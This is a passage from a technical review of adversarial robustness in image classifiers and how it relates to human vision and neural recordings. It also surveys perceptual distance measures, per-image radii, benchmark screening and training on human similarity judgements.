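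Relying more on shape is also not enough to give a network the same invariances as people. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which discourages networks from using texture. People found these networks' metamers no easier to recognise than those of ordinary networks.

### Correlations across many networks

Hoak and colleagues examined the reverse question of whether more human-like networks are more robust. They scored 144 ImageNet networks on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that compares networks with primate brain recordings and human behaviour, and also tests them on difficult image sets. They then attacked every network with AutoAttack at three small ℓ∞ radii. The table gives the share of the variation in robust accuracy explained by the average score in each group of benchmarks.

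| Average score | Radius 0.25/255 | Radius 0.5/255 | Radius 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on difficult images | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

At the largest radius, none of the three relationships was statistically significant. Individual benchmarks were more strongly associated with robustness than the averages were, and measures of reliance on shape were among the most strongly associated, in line with Gavrikov and colleagues' results. Many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger radii.

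The largest radius is a quarter of the usual radius for ImageNet. Hoak and colleagues chose small radii to spread out the networks' scores, since most networks without adversarial training would otherwise score near zero. Their figures therefore describe how slight differences in robustness relate to human likeness across a mixed collection of networks, and are less informative about those at the top of the leaderboard.

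Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, studied which parts of an image adversarial attacks change. They used maps, based on data from human participants, that show which parts of an object matter for recognising it, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. For each of 283 networks, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed its classification and computed the correlation between the perturbation and the human map.

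More accurate networks required larger perturbations (correlation 0.70), but the perturbations matched the human maps less well as accuracy rose (correlation −0.53). For the most accurate network, at 89.57%, the match was −0.15, so attacks on it tended to avoid the parts of the image that people rely on. For an older network with 78.98% accuracy, the match was 0.38. A network can therefore require a larger perturbation without relying on the same parts of the image as people do.

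Adversarially trained networks were a partial exception. They tolerated large perturbations, and attacks on them matched the human maps moderately well, but they were less accurate. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a follow-up by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, reports that adversarial training improves both tolerance and the match with people. This supports the feature account, although the maps only record where people look for evidence, so a network could attend to a monkey's face as people do and still use it differently.

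Training directly on the human maps worked better. Linsley and colleagues penalised networks for using different parts of the image from people, a method called the neural harmonizer. Attacks on harmonised networks matched the human maps more closely than attacks on any other network. A harmonised ResNet-50 withstood perturbations of 14.69 on average, less than the 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but it was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Training that includes human data can therefore make a network both more robust and more likely to use the parts of an image that people use.

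In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) found that adversarially trained image classifiers resemble human vision in how they represent moving scenes. Successive frames of a video trace a winding path through pixel space, and human vision straightens it. The bend in a network's path at a given frame is the angle between the change in its representation going into that frame and the change coming out of it. Every adversarially trained classifier they tested had a straighter path than its ordinary counterpart. Networks built to withstand blur, noise or small shifts did not straighten videos in this way. This is evidence of a property shared with human vision, but a straight path doesn't determine which class a network gives to the scene.

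### Neurons in the visual and auditory system

Neuroscientists use networks to predict how brain cells respond to pictures. Feather and colleagues found that the usual scores for these predictions hardly reflected how recognisable a network's metamers were. Many quite different networks predict responses to ordinary photographs about equally well.

Prince (2025) proposed a stricter test, called parametric neural control. Researchers fit a network to a recording site in a monkey's brain, use the network to design pictures that should raise the site's activity by set amounts, and then check whether the activity rises as predicted. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, a conference abstract on this method, compares an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50. The two predicted responses to natural images almost equally well, but they differed greatly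 in how well their pictures controlled the neurons, and the robust network's pictures did so precisely. Another abstract, in the *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), reports that intended and actual responses correlated above 0.8 at some sites when robust networks were used.

According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, some networks whose own images fail to control neurons can still predict which images from other networks will succeed. The robust classifiers behaved similarly in Reznik and colleagues' experiment. Each did much better on images designed to make other classifiers disagree than on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. A network's worst failures are hard to detect without searching that network for them.

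McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, networks, likewise found that imperceptible changes to a picture greatly altered the responses predicted by most networks used as brain models. For hearing, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, report that robust networks predict activity better across the whole human auditory cortex. They used sounds chosen to make networks disagree, which helps to explain why comparisons on ordinary sounds had missed the difference.

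It is unclear how much we can infer about labels from these results. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used a robust ResNet-50 to steer the activity of small groups of neurons in three macaques. The neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. At one site, ordinary photographs produced 54 to 294 spikes per second, while slightly altered versions produced an average of 514. The effects were weaker and less precise than the network predicted, and the study did not compare the robust network with an ordinary one.

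The altered photographs looked almost unchanged to the researchers, so neurons that contribute to recognition can evidently respond very differently to two pictures that look the same. A network could reproduce those neurons' responses well and still assign images to the wrong categories, because the label also depends on how later stages process those responses.

### How likeness and disagreement fit together

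As Reznik and colleagues point out, adversarial training does not directly constrain a network's class boundaries far from its training images. A simple model shows how this could produce nearly all of the findings above.

Suppose a picture has three cues to whether it shows a dog or a crab: the outline, the broad surface pattern, and a faint pattern that people can't see. In photographs, all three indicate the same class. People weigh the outline and the surface pattern equally. An ordinary network uses the faint pattern, one robust network uses only the outline, and another uses only the surface pattern. Small perturbations can reverse the faint pattern but not the other two cues, so both robust networks have perfect robust accuracy.

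A search for images that the ordinary network and either robust network label differently can leave a dog's outline and surface intact and reverse the faint pattern. People then say "dog", as the robust network does, and they also tended to agree with the robust network in the CIFAR-10 experiment. A large change to the outline, designed with the first robust network, can also make people see a crab, much as perturbations from robust networks changed what people reported seeing in earlier experiments.

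When the search looks for images that the two robust networks label differently, it produces a dog's outline with a crab's surface. People go with whichever cue is stronger in that picture, and their labels match each network's about half the time. Similarly, a metamer of the outline network keeps the dog's outline but may have any surface, so people recognise it more often than a metamer of the ordinary network, which need not preserve the outline or the surface.

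The real networks surely differ in subtler ways than this, and nobody has shown that they divide up the visible cues so neatly. But the model explains why robust accuracy could stop predicting agreement with people once a network has stopped using the faint patterns. A higher score then means that the network uses the same visible cues more consistently, and the training objective doesn't reward it for weighing them as people do.

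## Definitions of robustness that follow human labels more closely

A norm ball contains some images that people label differently from the original and leaves out many that they label the same. Several researchers have tried to replace it with a set that fits human labels better. Others have instead trained networks on human judgements. If robustness in norm balls and agreement with people are correlated, methods that improve agreement should usually also make networks more robust in norm balls.

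### Measuring distance with a network

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the activations that two pictures produce in a neural network. At every position in every layer, they rescale the activations to length 1, so that only their pattern counts. They then divide by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and join everything into one long vector φ(x). The distance between two pictures is

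$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

The set of pictures within a given LPIPS distance has no simple shape, so an attacker can't stay inside it by clipping pixel values. The strongest attack that Laidlaw and colleagues built adds a penalty for leaving the set:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2-\varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero within the limit ε and grows in proportion to any excess, and the attack adjusts the weight λ until the perturbed image is within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training runs a version of this attack that takes less compute on each training image, then trains the network on the perturbed image with the original label. φ can come from a fixed AlexNet or from the activations of the network being trained.

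To check LPIPS distance against human vision, the researchers showed people two pictures in turn, for a second each, and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for an attack, computed with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. That figure compares averages over attacks, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS works on a single image. The study also didn't ask participants which class they saw.

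The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. "All five" is the share of images on which a network withstood all five attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, warping and recolouring. Perceptual training did not use any of these attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
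| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, own activations | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet's activations | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Perceptual training therefore produces, as a by-product, about as much norm-bounded robustness as ℓ2 training does, but less ℓ∞ robustness than ℓ∞ training. The shortfall is larger on CIFAR-10, where the perceptually trained network that used its own activations had 30.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and the ℓ∞-trained network had 49.0%.

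Laidlaw and colleagues also report that perceptual training raised average accuracy on unfamiliar attacks by around 15 points. But for networks trained on a single attack, they seem to have divided the sum of four accuracies by five. Dividing by four gives the ℓ2-trained network an average of 39.2%, compared with 48.6% for the best perceptual network on the same four attacks. The gain is then about nine points, all of it from warping and recolouring. This is still encouraging, because people easily ignore mild versions of both.

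The results in the last column of the table are much worse. The LPIPS attack, which Laidlaw and colleagues describe as imperceptible, still fools even the best network on more than 97% of images. A network trained on an approximation of all the changes people fail to notice can therefore still make a sensitivity error very close to almost every photograph.

### Does a better distance presuppose the answer?

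Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance fully aligned with human labels would already solve the classification task. Addepalli and colleagues consider finding such a distance at least as hard as building a network that reproduces human labels. This seems like a reason to give up on learned distances, since finding a perfect one would mean having already solved the task it was meant to help with.

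But an imperfect distance can still be better than a norm. In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, LPIPS matched people's judgements better than ℓ2 did, even when it was computed from an untrained network. Such a network can't recognise anything, so improving on the norm doesn't require solving recognition first. LPIPS computed from AlexNet, an early network, also matched people's judgements slightly more closely than LPIPS computed from a ResNet-50, which is a better classifier.

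The objection is stronger near the point where the human label changes. A rough distance measure is enough to show that a slightly warped image of a dog is closer to the original than an image of a crab is. But deciding whether a heavily altered image still shows a dog takes something close to human judgement, and a benchmark with a large radius depends on many such decisions.

### How an attacker can exploit a learned distance

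A learned distance is computed by a neural network, which an attacker can also fool. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues write in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that all neural perceptual distances are vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

A distance based on a network's activations can be too large. Engstrom and colleagues found that a barely visible change to one picture can make a conventional network represent it almost exactly like another. The distance would treat this change as enormous, although people see the same picture. The change would then fall outside the allowed set, so training a defence on that set may never include it, but a real attacker could still use it.

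A distance computed from a network's activations can also be too small. Feather and colleagues' model metamers produce nearly the same activations as a photograph, yet people often can't recognise them. If such an image counted as a near copy during training, the classifier would learn to keep the original label on a picture in which people see no class. LPIPS also compares early layers, whose metamers people recognise more easily, so this weakness is harder for an attacker to exploit.

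Addepalli and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. LPIPS based on a conventional AlexNet failed to separate attacked images that kept their class from those that had changed it, while LPIPS based on an adversarially trained network separated them well. The correlation of 0.94 doesn't contradict this, because noticing that a picture has changed is different from seeing another class in it. The finding also gives some support to the feature account, because training in norm balls made the network's activations a better guide to what people see.

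### Letting the target label change

Addepalli and colleagues needed that distinction because they wanted to train at a radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual radius. In their example, a perturbation of that size makes a frog start to look like a deer, but adversarial training still trains the classifier to answer "frog". When they raised the radius of the usual adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.12% to 64.93%.

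Their method trains more or less as usual up to 12/255, on the assumption that people can't see changes of that size. Beyond it, training alternates between two steps:

1. Search for an image with a high loss but a small LPIPS distance from the original, so that it should still show the original class. Train the network to answer as it does for the original.
2. Run an ordinary attack at a larger radius to get a strongly altered image x + δ̂, then pull it back to the current limit to get x + δ̃. Train the network's answer on x + δ̃ toward the mixture

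$$\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(x+\hat\delta)$$

Suppose the network is certain that the original shows a frog, and gives the strongly altered picture an 80% probability of being a deer and 20% of being a frog. With α = 0.75, the target for the picture in between is 80% frog and 20% deer. The network may thus become less sure of "frog" as the picture becomes more like a deer.

The new method improved norm-bounded robustness over AWP, the leading method that used no extra data, even at the usual radius. On a large CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 56.17% to 58.04%, while accuracy on unaltered images practically didn't change. At 16/255, accuracy rose from 30.87% to 35.31% under two gradient-free attacks, which the researchers chose because the perturbed images tend to keep their class. Robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations also improved.

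The method's weak point is that Addepalli and colleagues use the network's own prediction on the strongly altered image in place of a human label. If the network has learned the wrong features for deer, this step reinforces the mistake. The scores are also hard to interpret without human labels. In an experiment on a smaller network, removing both the LPIPS term and the mixed targets raised accuracy under a gradient-based attack at 16/255 from 22.73% to 24.93%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 80.24% to 77.16%. The full method may score lower under attack because it correctly changes its answer when the attack has changed what the image shows, or because it is less robust on images that still show the original object.

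### A different radius for each image

Addepalli and colleagues also noticed that low-contrast images change class under smaller perturbations than high-contrast ones, so any single radius is too large for some images and too small for others.

A single radius for all points can be too small for some of them, even when the classes are perfectly separate. For example, class 0 might have points at (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9), and class 1 points at (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2). The left-hand pair is 0.2 apart, so a common radius can't exceed 0.1 without the balls overlapping. A classifier with a horizontal boundary at height 1 passes the robustness test at radius 0.1. But on the right, this boundary is only 0.1 from the class 0 point, even though the two points there are 1.1 apart and the boundary could be farther from it.

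*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) proposes comparing a classifier h with the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier possible for the data. The classifier h fails at a point x if it mislabels x or if its label changes anywhere in the largest ball around x on which the Bayes classifier's label stays the same. This requirement can't conflict with accuracy, because the Bayes classifier meets it wherever it labels x correctly. *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022) develops the argument more fully.

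Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for photographs, so they estimate each radius from the training data. Let ρ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest training example with another label, and give x a ball of radius cρ(x). With c at most ½, balls with different labels never overlap. If the balls around two such points x and x′ did share a point, then

$$\|x-x'\|<c\,\rho(x)+c\,\rho(x')\le 2c\,\|x-x'\|\le\|x-x'\|$$

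which is impossible. In the example, both right-hand points get a radius of 0.55 and both left-hand points get 0.1.

They then add random points from each ball to the training data. They prove that, if every input has one definite label, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point still approaches perfect accuracy as the data grow. Guaranteeing this takes at least 3^d·d^(d/2) examples in d dimensions, which exceeds 10^6,800 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no useful assurance for images, and the experiments in the 2021 paper use only synthetic data. Testing random points is also much weaker than testing the worst point an attacker could choose. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) pursues the same goal with a classifier that keeps the best possible accuracy and makes the margin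 around each point as wide as that accuracy allows.

The distance from an image to the nearest training example of another class is a poor guide to where human labels change. If each ball's radius were half that distance (c = ½), every ball around a CIFAR-10 training image would have an ℓ∞ radius of at least 27/255, although some human labels change within 8/255. Training in such balls would teach the network to make invariance errors. A smaller c would help, but determining how small it should be requires human judgements.

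### Directions that lead toward other classes

Even a radius chosen for one image is the same in every direction. Gaziv and colleagues' participants could still recognise objects after random perturbations of size 30, but not after perturbations of the same size in well-chosen directions. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore propose a measure, Projected Displacement, that depends on a perturbation's direction as well as its size.

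Take an image x and a stored training image x̃ from another class, and let u be the direction from x to x̃. The threat of a perturbation δ is

$$d_{PD}(x,\delta)=\max_{u}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde x-x\|_2}$$

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the image along u. Muthukumar and colleagues set β to ½ and store 50 images of each class, which gives 49,950 directions for an ImageNet photograph. Moving halfway to a stored image has a threat of at least 1. A change at right angles to every direction has a threat of 0, however large it is.

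In an idealised version, u ranges over every direction in which the true label eventually changes, and the denominator is the exact distance to that change. Any δ that changes the true label then has a threat of at least 1, because it points in one of these directions and reaches at least as far as the change. A classifier that labels as people do would therefore keep its label under every perturbation with a threat below 1, which no norm can guarantee at a large radius. But computing this version requires knowing where the human label changes in every direction, so the circularity problem remains.

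The practical version did well on ordinary corruptions. Muthukumar and colleagues applied 150 corruptions, including blur, noise, snow and compression, each to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and compared them with changes that turn one photograph into another of a different class. The ℓ∞ norm could not separate the two groups, because many harmless corruptions change some pixels almost completely. Projected Displacement mostly separated them, about as well as DreamSim, a learned distance tuned on human similarity judgements. Unlike DreamSim, it needs no pretrained network. Researchers can also restrict it to the object's pixels. The threat assigned to a change in the background alone then drops from 1.4 to 0, which is closer to how people label.

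However, label changes are easy to detect when the whole photograph is replaced. The well-aimed changes in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment had a size of only 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Since ⟨δ, u⟩ can't exceed the size of δ, such a perturbation has a threat of at most 30/(½ × 130) ≈ 0.46 toward a stored image at that distance. Unless a stored image of another class lies within 60 of the original photograph, the perturbation counts as safe under the measure, even though most people would see it as changing the class.

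Muthukumar and colleagues also rescored six robust networks from RobustBench. At an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, the best network's accuracy rose from 25% to 32% once they also limited the threat, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. Their formula limits the threat to 16/255 too, or about 0.06, which is far stricter than the theorem's limit of 1. They also ran AutoAttack and then shrank its perturbations, and they say that attacks designed for the new limit would often give a lower, more accurate score. The higher accuracies therefore don't show that the networks had failed mainly on images whose human label had changed. They also don't show whether training with Projected Displacement would make a network more robust, which the researchers leave for others to study.

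### Removing invalid images from the benchmark

A simpler fix keeps the norm ball but discards attacked images that people no longer recognize as the original class, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. This raised the record-setting network's score without changing the network, so screening corrects the measurement of robustness but does not make a classifier more robust.

Screening of this kind can only raise a score, because it discounts some failures and does not check for invariance errors. Each network also has its own attacked images, so people must label a new set for every network on a leaderboard, and two networks' scores come from different test sets.

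Contrast might be an easier way to screen for images whose class survives the attack. Addepalli and colleagues tested their networks on groups of images with increasing contrast and found that their method's advantage over AWP grew with contrast. They take this as evidence that the gain comes from images that keep their class. But they based the link between contrast and human labels on their own inspection of examples, so it would need to be tested with participants before a benchmark could rely on it.

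### Training on human judgements

Researchers can also give a network information about how people see without defining a set of perturbations. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Given a dog, a fish and a chair, most people would presumably pick the chair, even though the dog and the fish look very different.

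Human answers are expensive, so the researchers stretched a small collection of them with a method called AligNet:

1. Adjust the representations of a large pretrained network until its choices resemble people's. This "teacher" matched 61.7% of human choices on new examples, where the variation between people limits any model to about 66.7%.
2. Group ImageNet photographs by the teacher's representations, and draw sets of three from the groups.
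3. Let the teacher estimate how likely people would be to choose each picture.
4. Train other networks to reproduce those probabilities.

They tested the networks on new judgements from 473 people, according to the technology news site The Decoder. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original networks matched the majority's choice 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. Two people agreed only 62% of the time, but an individual's answer is harder to predict than a majority's. The retrained networks were also less certain about the sets of pictures that people took longer to judge. In another test, which used cases where a retrained network and an unaligned one disagreed, every participant sided with the retrained network more often. This test resembles the experiments with controversial stimuli, except that people judged similarity instead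 of naming a class.

The retraining helped with ordinary recognition too. With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also improved on photographs from new subgroups of familiar classes, and by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A. These gains in "robustness" are little evidence of robustness to norm-bounded perturbations, because nobody altered the pixels of these photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues have good evidence that human judgements improve generalisation, but testing whether they also remove the model's reliance on the faint patterns that an attacker exploits would require attacks such as AutoAttack.

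Linsley and colleagues' neural harmonizer and Rauter and colleagues' training on relabelled digits are better evidence that human data can help make a network both robust and more human-like. Both used human data about the class itself or the evidence for it, which may matter more for resisting attacks than similarity judgments, such as that a dog is more like a fish than a chair.

Another possibility is to train on pictures more like those people see in everyday life, but results so far are mixed. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained on Ecoset, a photograph collection designed with human experience in mind, matched human similarity judgements poorly. People also see many blurred, dim and noisy scenes. Training on noisy images or on images edited with AugMix has made networks somewhat more tolerant of such changes, but AugMix gave little protection against ℓ∞ attacks.

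### Classifiers that model the whole picture

An ordinary classifier needs only enough evidence to separate the classes. A generative classifier instead estimates how probable the picture x would be if it belonged to each class c, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{k}p(x\mid k)\,p(k)}$$

Training a classifier to estimate how probable a picture is under each class encourages it to account for everything in the picture, including evidence that an ordinary network could ignore. The classifier can also detect that a picture fits no class. Suppose noise has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under "cat" and 10⁻¹² under "truck", and both classes are equally common. Bayes' rule gives "cat" a probability of 99.9%, a confident mistake like those ordinary networks make, but the two tiny probabilities show that neither class explains the picture.

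ABS and JEM-20, which learn how likely an image is, came closest to human judgments in Golan and colleagues' comparisons. Binary-ABS also resists norm-bounded attacks, but when Tramèr and colleagues made ℓ∞-bounded changes that turned one digit into another, it nearly always failed to recognize the new digit. This may be because it rounds pixels to black or white before passing the image to its generative model, which can erase a grey stroke that people read as part of the new digit.
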